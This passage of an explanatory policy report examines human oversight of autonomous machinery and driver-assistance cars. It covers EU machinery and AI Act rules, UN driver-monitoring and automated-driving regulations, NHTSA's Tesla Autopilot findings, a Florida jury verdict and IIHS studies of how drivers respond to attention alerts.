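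If the tractor is covered, the first duty confines it to its defined task and movement space, but the Regulation doesn't specify who defines that space. Mahler notes that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area, and that both change with new commands, software or attachments. The farmer may draw a different field on the tablet each day, or replace the seed drill with a wider harrow. If the farmer accidentally draws the boundary across a road, the tractor could stay inside it and still drive into traffic. Makers must block settings that could lead to danger, so they would probably have to check the farmer's boundary against a map.

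The tractor must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. A separate rule for machines in general requires a log of interventions and new safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. In the third year after an upload, an authority could therefore find out which version the tractor was running, but might no longer have the data on what that version decided.

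Both records exist only to show an authority that the machine complies, if the authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives an injured walker no right to see them. Mahler adds that other laws might still require their disclosure, and that data protection law may limit how long a company can keep personal data, such as images of people on the footpath. The Regulation doesn't list what counts as data on a decision, so a maker might store the camera pictures, or only a line showing that the tractor braked at 14:03.

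The last duty is to keep the machine correctable at all times, but the Regulation does not specify who must be able to correct it. The supervisor can't easily do so, because they may only start the tractor, stop it or move it to safety. The farmer cannot retrain the software either. Correcting a learned fault will often mean stopping the tractor until the maker's update arrives.

### Guidance that is not ready

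The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation. The guide will not be legally binding, but it will influence how manufacturers and inspectors interpret the Regulation. The guide is least complete on autonomous and learning machines. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026) reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions and planned to deal with overhead power lines before turning to autonomous mobile machinery.

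IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running update from a compliance-software company, reports that both topics were still unfinished in the autumn. On 5 November 2026, the expert group that advises the Commission on machinery approved four provisional chapters on seats and restraints, vibration, overhead power lines, and protection against tampering. The tampering chapter includes the five-year software log but not the limits on a machine's task and movement space, so the literal problem with the stop command remains, weeks before the Regulation applies.

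Technical standards have gaps too. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a note from Europe's construction equipment industry, reports that the Commission intends to carry over most existing machinery standards and is looking for gaps only where requirements are new or updated, such as those on autonomous behaviour and AI safety functions. It will still recognise standards that have gaps, but with restrictions. De Koning argues that the new law has made manufacturers' task harder because it is unclear which standards a highly automated machine should meet and to what extent.

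### The abilities Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It specifies what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, while the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for the supervisor's device.

*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from the German electrical engineering association VDE, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) list much the same things a person must be able to do. The table shows them next to the closest clauses of the Machinery Regulation.

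| What Article 14 requires a person to be able to do | Closest requirement in the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The supervisor has a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | None; makers must only avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration |
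| Interpret the output correctly | Some learning machines must explain their planned actions to operators |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | It must be possible to correct a self-evolving machine, but the supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to safety |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar means | The supervisor can stop the machine or move it to a safe state |

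The largest gap is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. After the tablet has correctly shown "path clear" a thousand times, the farmer may stop checking the camera picture, and the next message may be wrong. VDE's summary lists "prevention of automation bias" among the aims of Article 14, but the Act only requires the maker to enable the overseer to "remain aware" of the tendency. A paragraph in the manual might meet that requirement even if it doesn't change what the farmer does.

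*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds this duty hard to enforce. It also argues that the Act concentrates on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. On the farm, the context would include how many other jobs the farmer has to do while supervising.

The Act does place some duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system. According to VDE, deployers must follow the instructions for use, suspend use if risks or malfunctions appear, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for deployers to carry out. How much oversight is needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

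### The planned standard

Engineers need more detail than Article 14 gives them, and the European standard EN 18229 is supposed to provide it. Until early 2026, its first part was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, and guidance from AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor, still describes it that way. The standards bodies have since divided the work into three parts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May 2026 draft of EN 18229-1, covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to EN 18229-3.

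DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft of that third part on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three parts as still under development.

The draft addresses several questions that the Machinery Regulation leaves open. The table of contents published by DIN lists clauses on how much time a person has to react, on overloaded overseers, and on cases where no person could technically intervene in real time. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. The farmer with the tablet would mostly be intervening after alerts. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes further than making people aware of it. The draft also treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as functions separate from moving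 the system to a safe state.

A farmer can disregard a machine's false warning and override its decision to wait, but nobody can reverse a collision. A standard that makes engineers consider disregarding, overriding and reversing separately could prevent them from offering an "undo" button as protection against physical harm.

### Machinery moves out of the AI Act

Until July 2026, some machines were due to come under both laws. An AI system that served as a machine's safety component would have counted as high-risk under the AI Act if the machinery rules required an outside body to assess it. The farmer's tractor, which uses learned software to stop for people, might have been one of these machines.

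The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from one list in the AI Act to another. Almost none of the Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products on the new list, and Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery.

In exchange, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it adopts under powers from the Parliament and member states. These acts must reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028.

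The legislators justified the move as a way to avoid overlaps and simplify the rules. They also wrote that consultations and experience with the Act had shown heavier compliance costs than expected, partly because standards were late. Some duplication was real. Mahler had pointed out that both laws required human oversight and record-keeping but differed in the details. The AI Act required logs of "events" for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation required data on safety decisions for a year. However, another recital of the same omnibus describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour. If that is right, machinery law needs these additions, and their quality depends on the delegated acts. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French body concerned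 with occupational risks, similarly notes that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. This omission could weaken human control, because the tractor's maker might have to design it for a trained and alert supervisor while machinery law would not require the farm to provide one. The Machinery Regulation lets member states make rules to protect people who use machinery, and employers have general duties under workplace safety law. But those rules could differ between countries, and a farmer working alone may have no employer.

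### What applies in the meantime

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive for new machines on 20 January 2027. For about eighteen months after that, the tractor may have to meet the Regulation's rules on supervision, limits and records, but no equivalent of Article 14. During that time, its maker will have no specific duty to address automation bias, though the general rule against dangerous human errors will apply.

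Manufacturers will be able to rely on AI Act standards before machinery standards for AI exist. Under the omnibus, high-risk AI that meets an AI Act standard is presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. Manufacturers cannot yet use this presumption for human oversight, because the relevant standard, EN 18229-3, is still a draft.

The additions planned for 2028 will apply only to AI that would count as high-risk because it needs outside assessment and is either a safety component or the machine itself. The omnibus also clarified that software meant only to optimise performance or add convenience does not perform a safety function. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, so a route planner that might send the tractor onto a road could qualify. It would be high-risk only if it also needed outside assessment.

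Article 14 still applies directly to AI in other products, but only from 2 August 2028. These products include lifts, toys, medical devices, radio equipment, gas appliances, cableways and protective equipment. The same two conditions apply: the AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the product's own law must require outside assessment. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit Article 14 and other requirements because a sector's own law protects people equally well.

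Older designs may be exempt for much longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a lift model with high-risk AI before August 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Two lifts installed in the same week of 2030 could therefore be subject to different legal requirements for human oversight.

The AI Act will also continue to cover certain uses of software, whatever device runs it. Mahler gives the example of a robot running migration-control software, which can be high-risk because of what it does. Article 14 applies to such uses from 2 December 2027. The same robot may then be subject to machinery law for its movements and the AI Act for its assessments of people.

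### Products in the home

The Machinery Regulation's exclusion for household appliances covers many household robots, such as a typical robot vacuum cleaner. Robot mowers fall outside it, because the Commission's guidance on the old directive limits "household appliances" to those used for housekeeping tasks such as cleaning and cooking, and treats garden machines as machinery.

The mower appears to fit the definition of autonomous mobile machinery, so it might need a supervisory function and have to stop working when that function is inactive. Read literally, the rule would prevent it from mowing while the owner's phone was switched off. Makers will presumably argue that remote supervision is not "relevant" to a small machine in an enclosed garden, and for a slow mower with good sensors they may be right. The vacuum cleaner falls under the EU's electrical and radio equipment laws, which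 require it to be safe but don't require anything like a supervisory function.

Article 14 is unlikely to fill the gap for most household robots. A connected vacuum cleaner is radio equipment, which remains on the AI Act's main list, but its AI would still have to meet both conditions for high-risk status. Even then, nobody in the home would have a deployer's duties, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. That exclusion is reasonable, since households can hardly be required to appoint trained overseers, but it means a household product has to be safe with an owner who is untrained and often absent.

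The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe consumer products. It applies where no more specific safety law does. The factors that determine safety include the needs of vulnerable users, such as children and older people, and, where relevant, a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". A maker must therefore consider what a home robot might learn to do, but the regulation does not require an override, a remote stop or a record of decisions. An authority can judge a self-driving toy unsafe if it pushes a toddler towards the stairs, whether or not the toy has a stop button.

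Great Britain has separate rules with a similar structure. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 require producers to supply only safe consumer products and likewise set no general requirement for human control. In 2022, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the national regulator, published research highlighting AI products that change after they are sold, which are difficult to regulate under a system designed around the point of sale. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers set new product requirements, which could include an override or a stop function in household robots.

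## How do regulators keep drivers attentive when the car steers itself?

A car with driver assistance can steer, brake and accelerate for an hour while the driver, who remains responsible for it, only watches. Because people find it hard to keep watching, regulators require carmakers to fit systems that check whether drivers are paying attention. These systems cannot detect attention directly, so they infer it from where the driver's hands are and where the driver is looking.

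### What a car can measure

The oldest method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the twisting force on the wheel. The software treats a small extra force as a sign that a hand is there. The method is cheap because power steering already needs such a sensor. However, an attentive driver with a light grip may produce no measurable force and get a needless warning, and a weight clipped to the rim can produce enough force to be mistaken for a hand. Some carmakers instead fit a rim that detects touch, which solves the light-grip problem.

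Neither method shows whether the driver is watching the road. The Drive's *Tesla nearing recall for Autopilot as feds escalate investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the data indicated hands on the wheel, but the drivers took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert before the final minute, and four of those gave none at all.

Cameras can detect some inattention that steering-wheel sensors miss. A camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works at night, tracks the pupils to estimate where the driver is looking. If sunglasses or glare hide the eyes, the software can use head position instead, but this is less accurate because a driver can face forwards while looking down at a phone.

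Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group in Brussels, makes this objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The introduction to the main international rule on driver assistance also acknowledges that monitoring systems look for physical signs and cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement".

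### UN Regulation 171, step by step

That rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024. UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the agreement under which many countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation covers Level 2 systems, under the name "driver control assistance systems". A carmaker must show an approval authority that its system complies, using documents, track tests and drives on public roads.

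The system must be off each time the car starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver may switch it on. It may begin to assist only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the monitoring is working. The driver must be able to switch it off at any time. Overriding its steering by turning the wheel must take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what is needed to lift a five-kilogram bag.

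The original text defines two kinds of disengagement. Drivers are "motorically" disengaged when they take their hands off the wheel, and "visually" disengaged when their eyes or head point away from every area that matters to driving at that moment. The carmaker decides which areas matter, but cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel. A driver who has looked away counts as engaged again only after looking back for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it. Carmakers must also deal with drivers who keep glancing away.

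The regulation sets a deadline for each warning. The table shows the cumulative deadline for each step, counted from when the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away while driving faster than 10 km/h.

| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request to put hands or eyes back | 5 seconds, or 10 if the system confirms that the driver is watching the road | 5 seconds |
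| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 15 or 20 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Alert to take control immediately | No separate deadline | 13 seconds |
| Car begins to stop by itself | 25 or 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

Carmakers may warn drivers sooner or skip stages. At 120 km/h, a car that used all the time allowed would travel about 170 metres before it prompted the driver to look up, and about 600 metres before it began to stop.

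If the driver never responds, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A car that can change lanes after the driver confirms, or without driver input, must also be able to change lanes while making this stop on a motorway. It should move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where that is possible and safe. After more than one such stop in a trip, the system must not let the driver switch it on again until the car is next started. A driver could therefore ignore every warning until the car stops once, and still use the system again on the same trip.

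UNECE warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. The regulation therefore also requires carmakers to provide free information about the system's limits and forbids them from misleading customers about its level of automation. But UNECE acknowledges that neither the regulation nor an approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand this information.

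### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car chooses

The original regulation left room for rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres that the car starts without asking, and two later sets of amendments added them. The first, the 01 series, lets approved systems start manoeuvres themselves and omit requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules. Governments had six months to object and none did, so these amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations (2025) notice to the countries concerned.

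UNECE's vehicle regulators adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Because it has a similar period for objections, it was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. It extends manoeuvres that the system initiates beyond motorways. According to ETSC, a car will be able to overtake without the driver's confirmation on any type of road if the driver's hands are on the wheel, and on motorways even if they are not. The amendments also strengthen driver monitoring and warnings.

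Some governments doubted the changes were wise. According to the record of a January 2026 meeting in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway's representative asked much the same, and worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the drafting group, a Russian official, replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The chair's reply explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it does not answer the question about evidence.

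The regulators were already considering another extension. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a May 2026 proposal would define "highway-like" roads as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between opposing traffic, and no crossings or junctions at road level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China's expert found the idea incompatible with China's road classification, and that Norway's expert asked what the safety benefit would be. The working group still sent the text forward for a vote in November 2026.

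There is a reasonable case for dropping hands-on requests, because the 11 crashes above show that a hand on the wheel reveals little about attention. A camera that catches a driver looking at a phone may be the better safeguard. But a hand on the wheel is already where the driver will need it in an emergency, and experiments on takeover times suggest that seconds matter. ETSC's Frank Mütze calls it "a recipe for disaster" to ask people to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then step in within a split second.

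### The EU's distraction warning

Since 7 July 2026, every new car, van, truck and bus in regular production for the EU has had to warn drivers who look away for too long, whether or not the vehicle is steering itself. The EU had applied the requirement to new vehicle types two years earlier. Carmakers may use any technology that detects prolonged visual distraction, and Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out that the rule requires neither a camera nor facial recognition. In practice, carmakers usually use a camera, and news reports often describe the rule as requiring a driver-facing one in every car. The French government's Service-Public also explains the system as a camera behind the steering wheel.

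In new European cars, the general distraction warning must come within 6 seconds at speeds from 20 to 49 km/h, and within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. The 3.5-second limit is shorter than the 5 seconds that UN Regulation 171 allows before the first request to look up, so the general warning may sound before the one designed for assisted driving.

The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) describes the warning system's purpose as keeping drivers focused, but the system measures only how long they look away. It does not test whether a driver has noticed a cyclist ahead, understands what the assistance system is about to do, or could take over in time. It also does no more than warn the driver, whereas a system approved under Regulation 171 must eventually stop the car.

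### What investigators found about Autopilot

The fullest evidence on what happens when attention checks are weak comes from the US regulator NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA was first concerned about Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles, then widened its inquiry. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

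NHTSA set aside 377 of those crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash, or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. In another 145, the car lost grip, typically on wet roads, and in 111, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control kept running.

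For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for more than ten in 19 of those. NHTSA also found that, in 135 incidents where it examined drivers' actions, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

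NHTSA found that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". The finding shows that Tesla's attention checks could not distinguish an attentive driver from an inattentive one, though it does not prove that better monitoring would have prevented each crash.

The measurements also show the limits of the newer UN timings. In 50 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared would hit it before the first eyes-on request was due. Automatic braking might still help.

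NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with few limits on the system's use. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, while the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. Investigators thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. They also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

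Nobody knows how often cars crash with Autopilot on. Tesla mostly receives automatic reports of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to American police. NHTSA therefore based its conclusion on how the crashes happened as well as how many there were.

### The recall, and whether it worked

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for all its models with any version of Autopilot. The company accepted that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". As the remedy, Tesla sent the cars a software update with more prominent alerts and additional checks on drivers. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) shows that 2,002,587 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had received it by July 2025.

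The recall's completion rate of nearly 99 per cent measures how many cars received the software, not whether drivers watch the road more carefully. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 because of the recall. *EA22002 Close Resume* described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, set out in *RQ24009 Open Resume*, into whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers reverse it.

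NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more ambitious system, which follows a route through city streets. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that FSD had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), a Chinese news agency report, cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

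Paying attention may help drivers less in the red-light cases than in the Autopilot crashes. A driver can see a stationary fire engine from far away, but may not realise that the car is going to run a red light until it fails to slow down, and by then even an attentive driver has little time to react.

Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which federal filings listed Tesla's Autopilot or FSD as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026). This does not establish that the system caused the crashes. Redactions in the public records make it hard for outsiders to find out what the driver and the car were doing.

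### Full Self-Driving comes to Europe

While the American investigations continued, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved "FSD Supervised" on 10 April 2026. It used an EU procedure that lets a member state provisionally approve technology not yet covered by harmonised rules, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The approval applied only in the Netherlands at first, and other countries could each decide whether to accept it. In June, the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), was still assessing the system, particularly for Finnish conditions.

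RDW had tested FSD Supervised for more than a year and a half on its track and on public roads. RDW stressed that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that the authority analysed data from cars driven in Europe, collected its own data, and continues to monitor the system on the road.

RDW also concluded that the system makes a positive contribution to road safety when drivers use it correctly. ETSC's letter *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) challenged that statement and objected that the system appears to go beyond even the 02 series of UN amendments. RDW's conclusion depends heavily on drivers using the system correctly. Autopilot might also have been safe for drivers who used it correctly, but NHTSA argued that foreseeable numbers of drivers would not.

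Approval across the EU requires a qualified majority vote by member states, which takes 15 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Italy's support in November brought the number of countries backing Tesla's system to 12 of 27, according to Prior (*Foreign Policy Journal*, 2026). Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the meeting had moved to 15 December 2026. Tesla now calls the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026), a name that describes the driver's role better than the old one did.

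### A jury divides the blame

American courts have had to decide how much responsibility a carmaker bears when a driver stops watching. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend.

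In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla must pay more than $42 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla had argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because pressing the accelerator had overridden the car's cruise control.

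Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or order a new trial. Failing that, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

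The appeal was still pending in August 2026. In its case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Of the issues in the appeal, this one matters most for attention monitoring. If the court agrees with the Chamber, a carmaker could defend weak monitoring by showing that its competitors' was no better. If the court upholds the verdict, juries could expect carmakers to guard against foreseeable misuse, even where no regulation requires a particular device.

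### The Xiaomi crash and China's response

Attention monitoring can work as designed and still leave the driver too little time to react. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at night on an expressway in Anhui province, eastern China, with its motorway assistance on. Roadworks had closed its side of the expressway and diverted traffic to the other. The car hit a concrete barrier, and all three people in it died. Xiaomi published this timeline from the car's data a few days later.

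| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assistance is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Car warns the driver about mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Car warns that the driver's hands are off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and brakes |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier |

The driver took over about a second after the obstacle warning, but this quick response did not prevent the crash, which followed within two to four seconds of the warning. A car at 116 km/h covers about 32 metres every second. The last attention warning had come more than seven minutes earlier, and the timeline cannot show whether the driver was watching the road in between or could have seen the roadworks sooner.

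China's industry ministry called carmakers to a meeting in April 2025 and told them not to exaggerate what their systems could do, to state the limits clearly, and to test software properly before sending it to customers' cars. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, intended to apply from 2027, while working separately on a standard for automated driving. The draft would require systems to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and would require tests on tracks and public roads. At the UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the country was still developing its standard and watching Regulation 171 closely.

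### How drivers adapt to the alerts

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, began rating the safeguards on driver assistance systems in March 2024. It checks whether a system monitors both hands and eyes, how quickly its alerts escalate, and what happens if the driver does not respond. It also checks whether the system will run with the seat belt unfastened or automatic emergency braking switched off. IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, two marginal, and one, on a Lexus, acceptable. None was rated good. The ratings cover how well a system is designed to prevent misuse, but not how often cars with it crash.

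In September 2024, IIHS also published a study of how drivers' behavior changes as they get used to the alerts. Fourteen people who had not used Autopilot before drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggering 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded within seconds, and after the first week far fewer warnings escalated beyond the first reminder. But as the weeks passed, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a warning ended, and they looked away and did other things more often around the time of the alerts.

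IIHS's observations suggest that escalated warnings fell partly because drivers had learned how much inattention the system allowed. A company could nonetheless present the fall as proof that its drivers had become more attentive. The study covered only 14 volunteers and one model of car, so it cannot show how common this is. In a companion study, 29 people who drove a Volvo with a similar system were also more likely to do other things with the assistance on than when driving unaided.

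In 2025 the IIHS reported a survey of more than 1,200 owners of cars with driver assistance. Owners whose systems stayed on when they nudged the wheel said they were more willing to keep their hands on it and steer in difficult situations than owners whose systems switched off. The survey didn't observe how they actually drove, but the result fits NHTSA's criticism of Autopilot for resisting the driver's steering. Carmakers may be able to keep drivers involved by making it easy for them to help steer, as well as by warning them when they stop paying attention.

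## Who is in control when the vehicle drives itself?

A person using driver assistance has to watch the road. In a vehicle with an automated driving system (ADS), that person may read or answer email, and a robotaxi passenger may sit in the back, out of reach of any steering wheel. The rules for these vehicles therefore have to specify when the system may return control to a person, whether someone on board may take control without being asked, and who intervenes when nobody on board can drive.

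On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts that partly answer this question. They share technical content but work differently in law. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into national rules. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU.

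### Adopted in June, binding later

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, established the template by consensus. The vote had no direct effect on vehicles on the road. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should then start its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and must tell the forum in writing if it decides it cannot.

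Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, but it was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, it was expected to take effect in about a month. The legal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July sets out a slower process. The draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It will take effect the same day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

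National and regional law comes after that. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), a law firm's briefing written before the vote, expected the EU to add the regulation to its type-approval rules soon after adoption.

### From switching on to handing back

The UN texts divide automated driving features into those that need a fallback user and those that do not, as the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT explains in *The UN GTR for ADS*. A motorway feature that lets a commuter read until the exit needs a fallback user, while a robotaxi does not.

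When the commuter presses the button on the motorway, the system may start driving only inside its operational design domain, and it must show clearly whether it is available, active or handing back control. Otherwise the commuter could believe the car is driving itself when it is not, which engineers call mode confusion. The maker must also guard against foreseeable misuse. Inside Global Tech gives the example of a safeguard that disables the manual controls while the system is active. This would prevent an accidental knock of the wheel from steering the car, but it would also prevent the commuter from steering on purpose.

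Ten kilometres later, the vehicle approaches roadworks that the system cannot handle. The system issues a takeover request, and before handing over control it must check that the commuter is ready, or "suitably engaged" in the language of the texts. Under the adopted wording, the signs of engagement are contact with the steering wheel and a gaze directed at "the driving task relevant area".

The drafters argued over that last phrase, and in spring 2026 they changed "a" relevant area to "the" relevant area. The proposal behind the change, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also listed the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display as the zones that make up the area. Depending on the feature and the traffic, a look at just one of them might be enough. This is more lenient than UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, under which a look at the instrument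 panel does not count as watching the road. The leniency is hard to justify, because a commuter who has been reading for half an hour arguably needs to see more of the road than a driver who glanced away for five seconds.

The list of zones is in a guidance document that adds no obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum was to consider the guidance in November 2026 and might adopt it in March 2027.

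If the commuter does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's name for a safe state. The maker is largely responsible for justifying how soon it does so. Japan's representative told the forum that the texts depend more on the safety case and on monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

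UN Regulation 157, an older rule in force since 2021, is more exact. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It treats the driver as unavailable unless the car has detected at least two signs of activity, such as a blink and a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. The car must then warn the driver and, if the warning has run for 15 seconds, issue a takeover request. Normally, it may not begin its emergency stop until ten seconds after that request. A driver who nods off could therefore sleep for most of a minute before the car begins to stop. This delay is acceptable only because the system is supposed to drive safely throughout.

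### Who may end automated driving?

The introduction to Regulation 157, reproduced by MarkLines, guarantees that the driver can override the system "at any time". The new texts are less clear, as their drafters recognized before the vote. A May 2026 work list, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, included deactivation and the transition from automated driving to driver assistance among the provisions that needed amendment.

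Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the road safety group ETSC submitted a series of change requests for the drafting group's October session. The summaries on GlobalAutoRegs show how much of the handover the adopted wording leaves open:

- A reader could take the text to mean that the system must begin to deactivate whenever the user asks. The five want a feature without a fallback user to begin only if it can tell that the person is available to drive.
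- The text does not clearly define when a deactivation that the system starts has begun. The five propose that an early notice to get ready should not count as the start.
- They want the system to abandon the handover if time runs out and the person is still not engaged. It would then go to a safe state or, if the user had asked for control, simply carry on driving. Either way it would have to tell the user why.
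- They want the system to give up control gradually, and to take some of it back if the car starts to behave unsafely.
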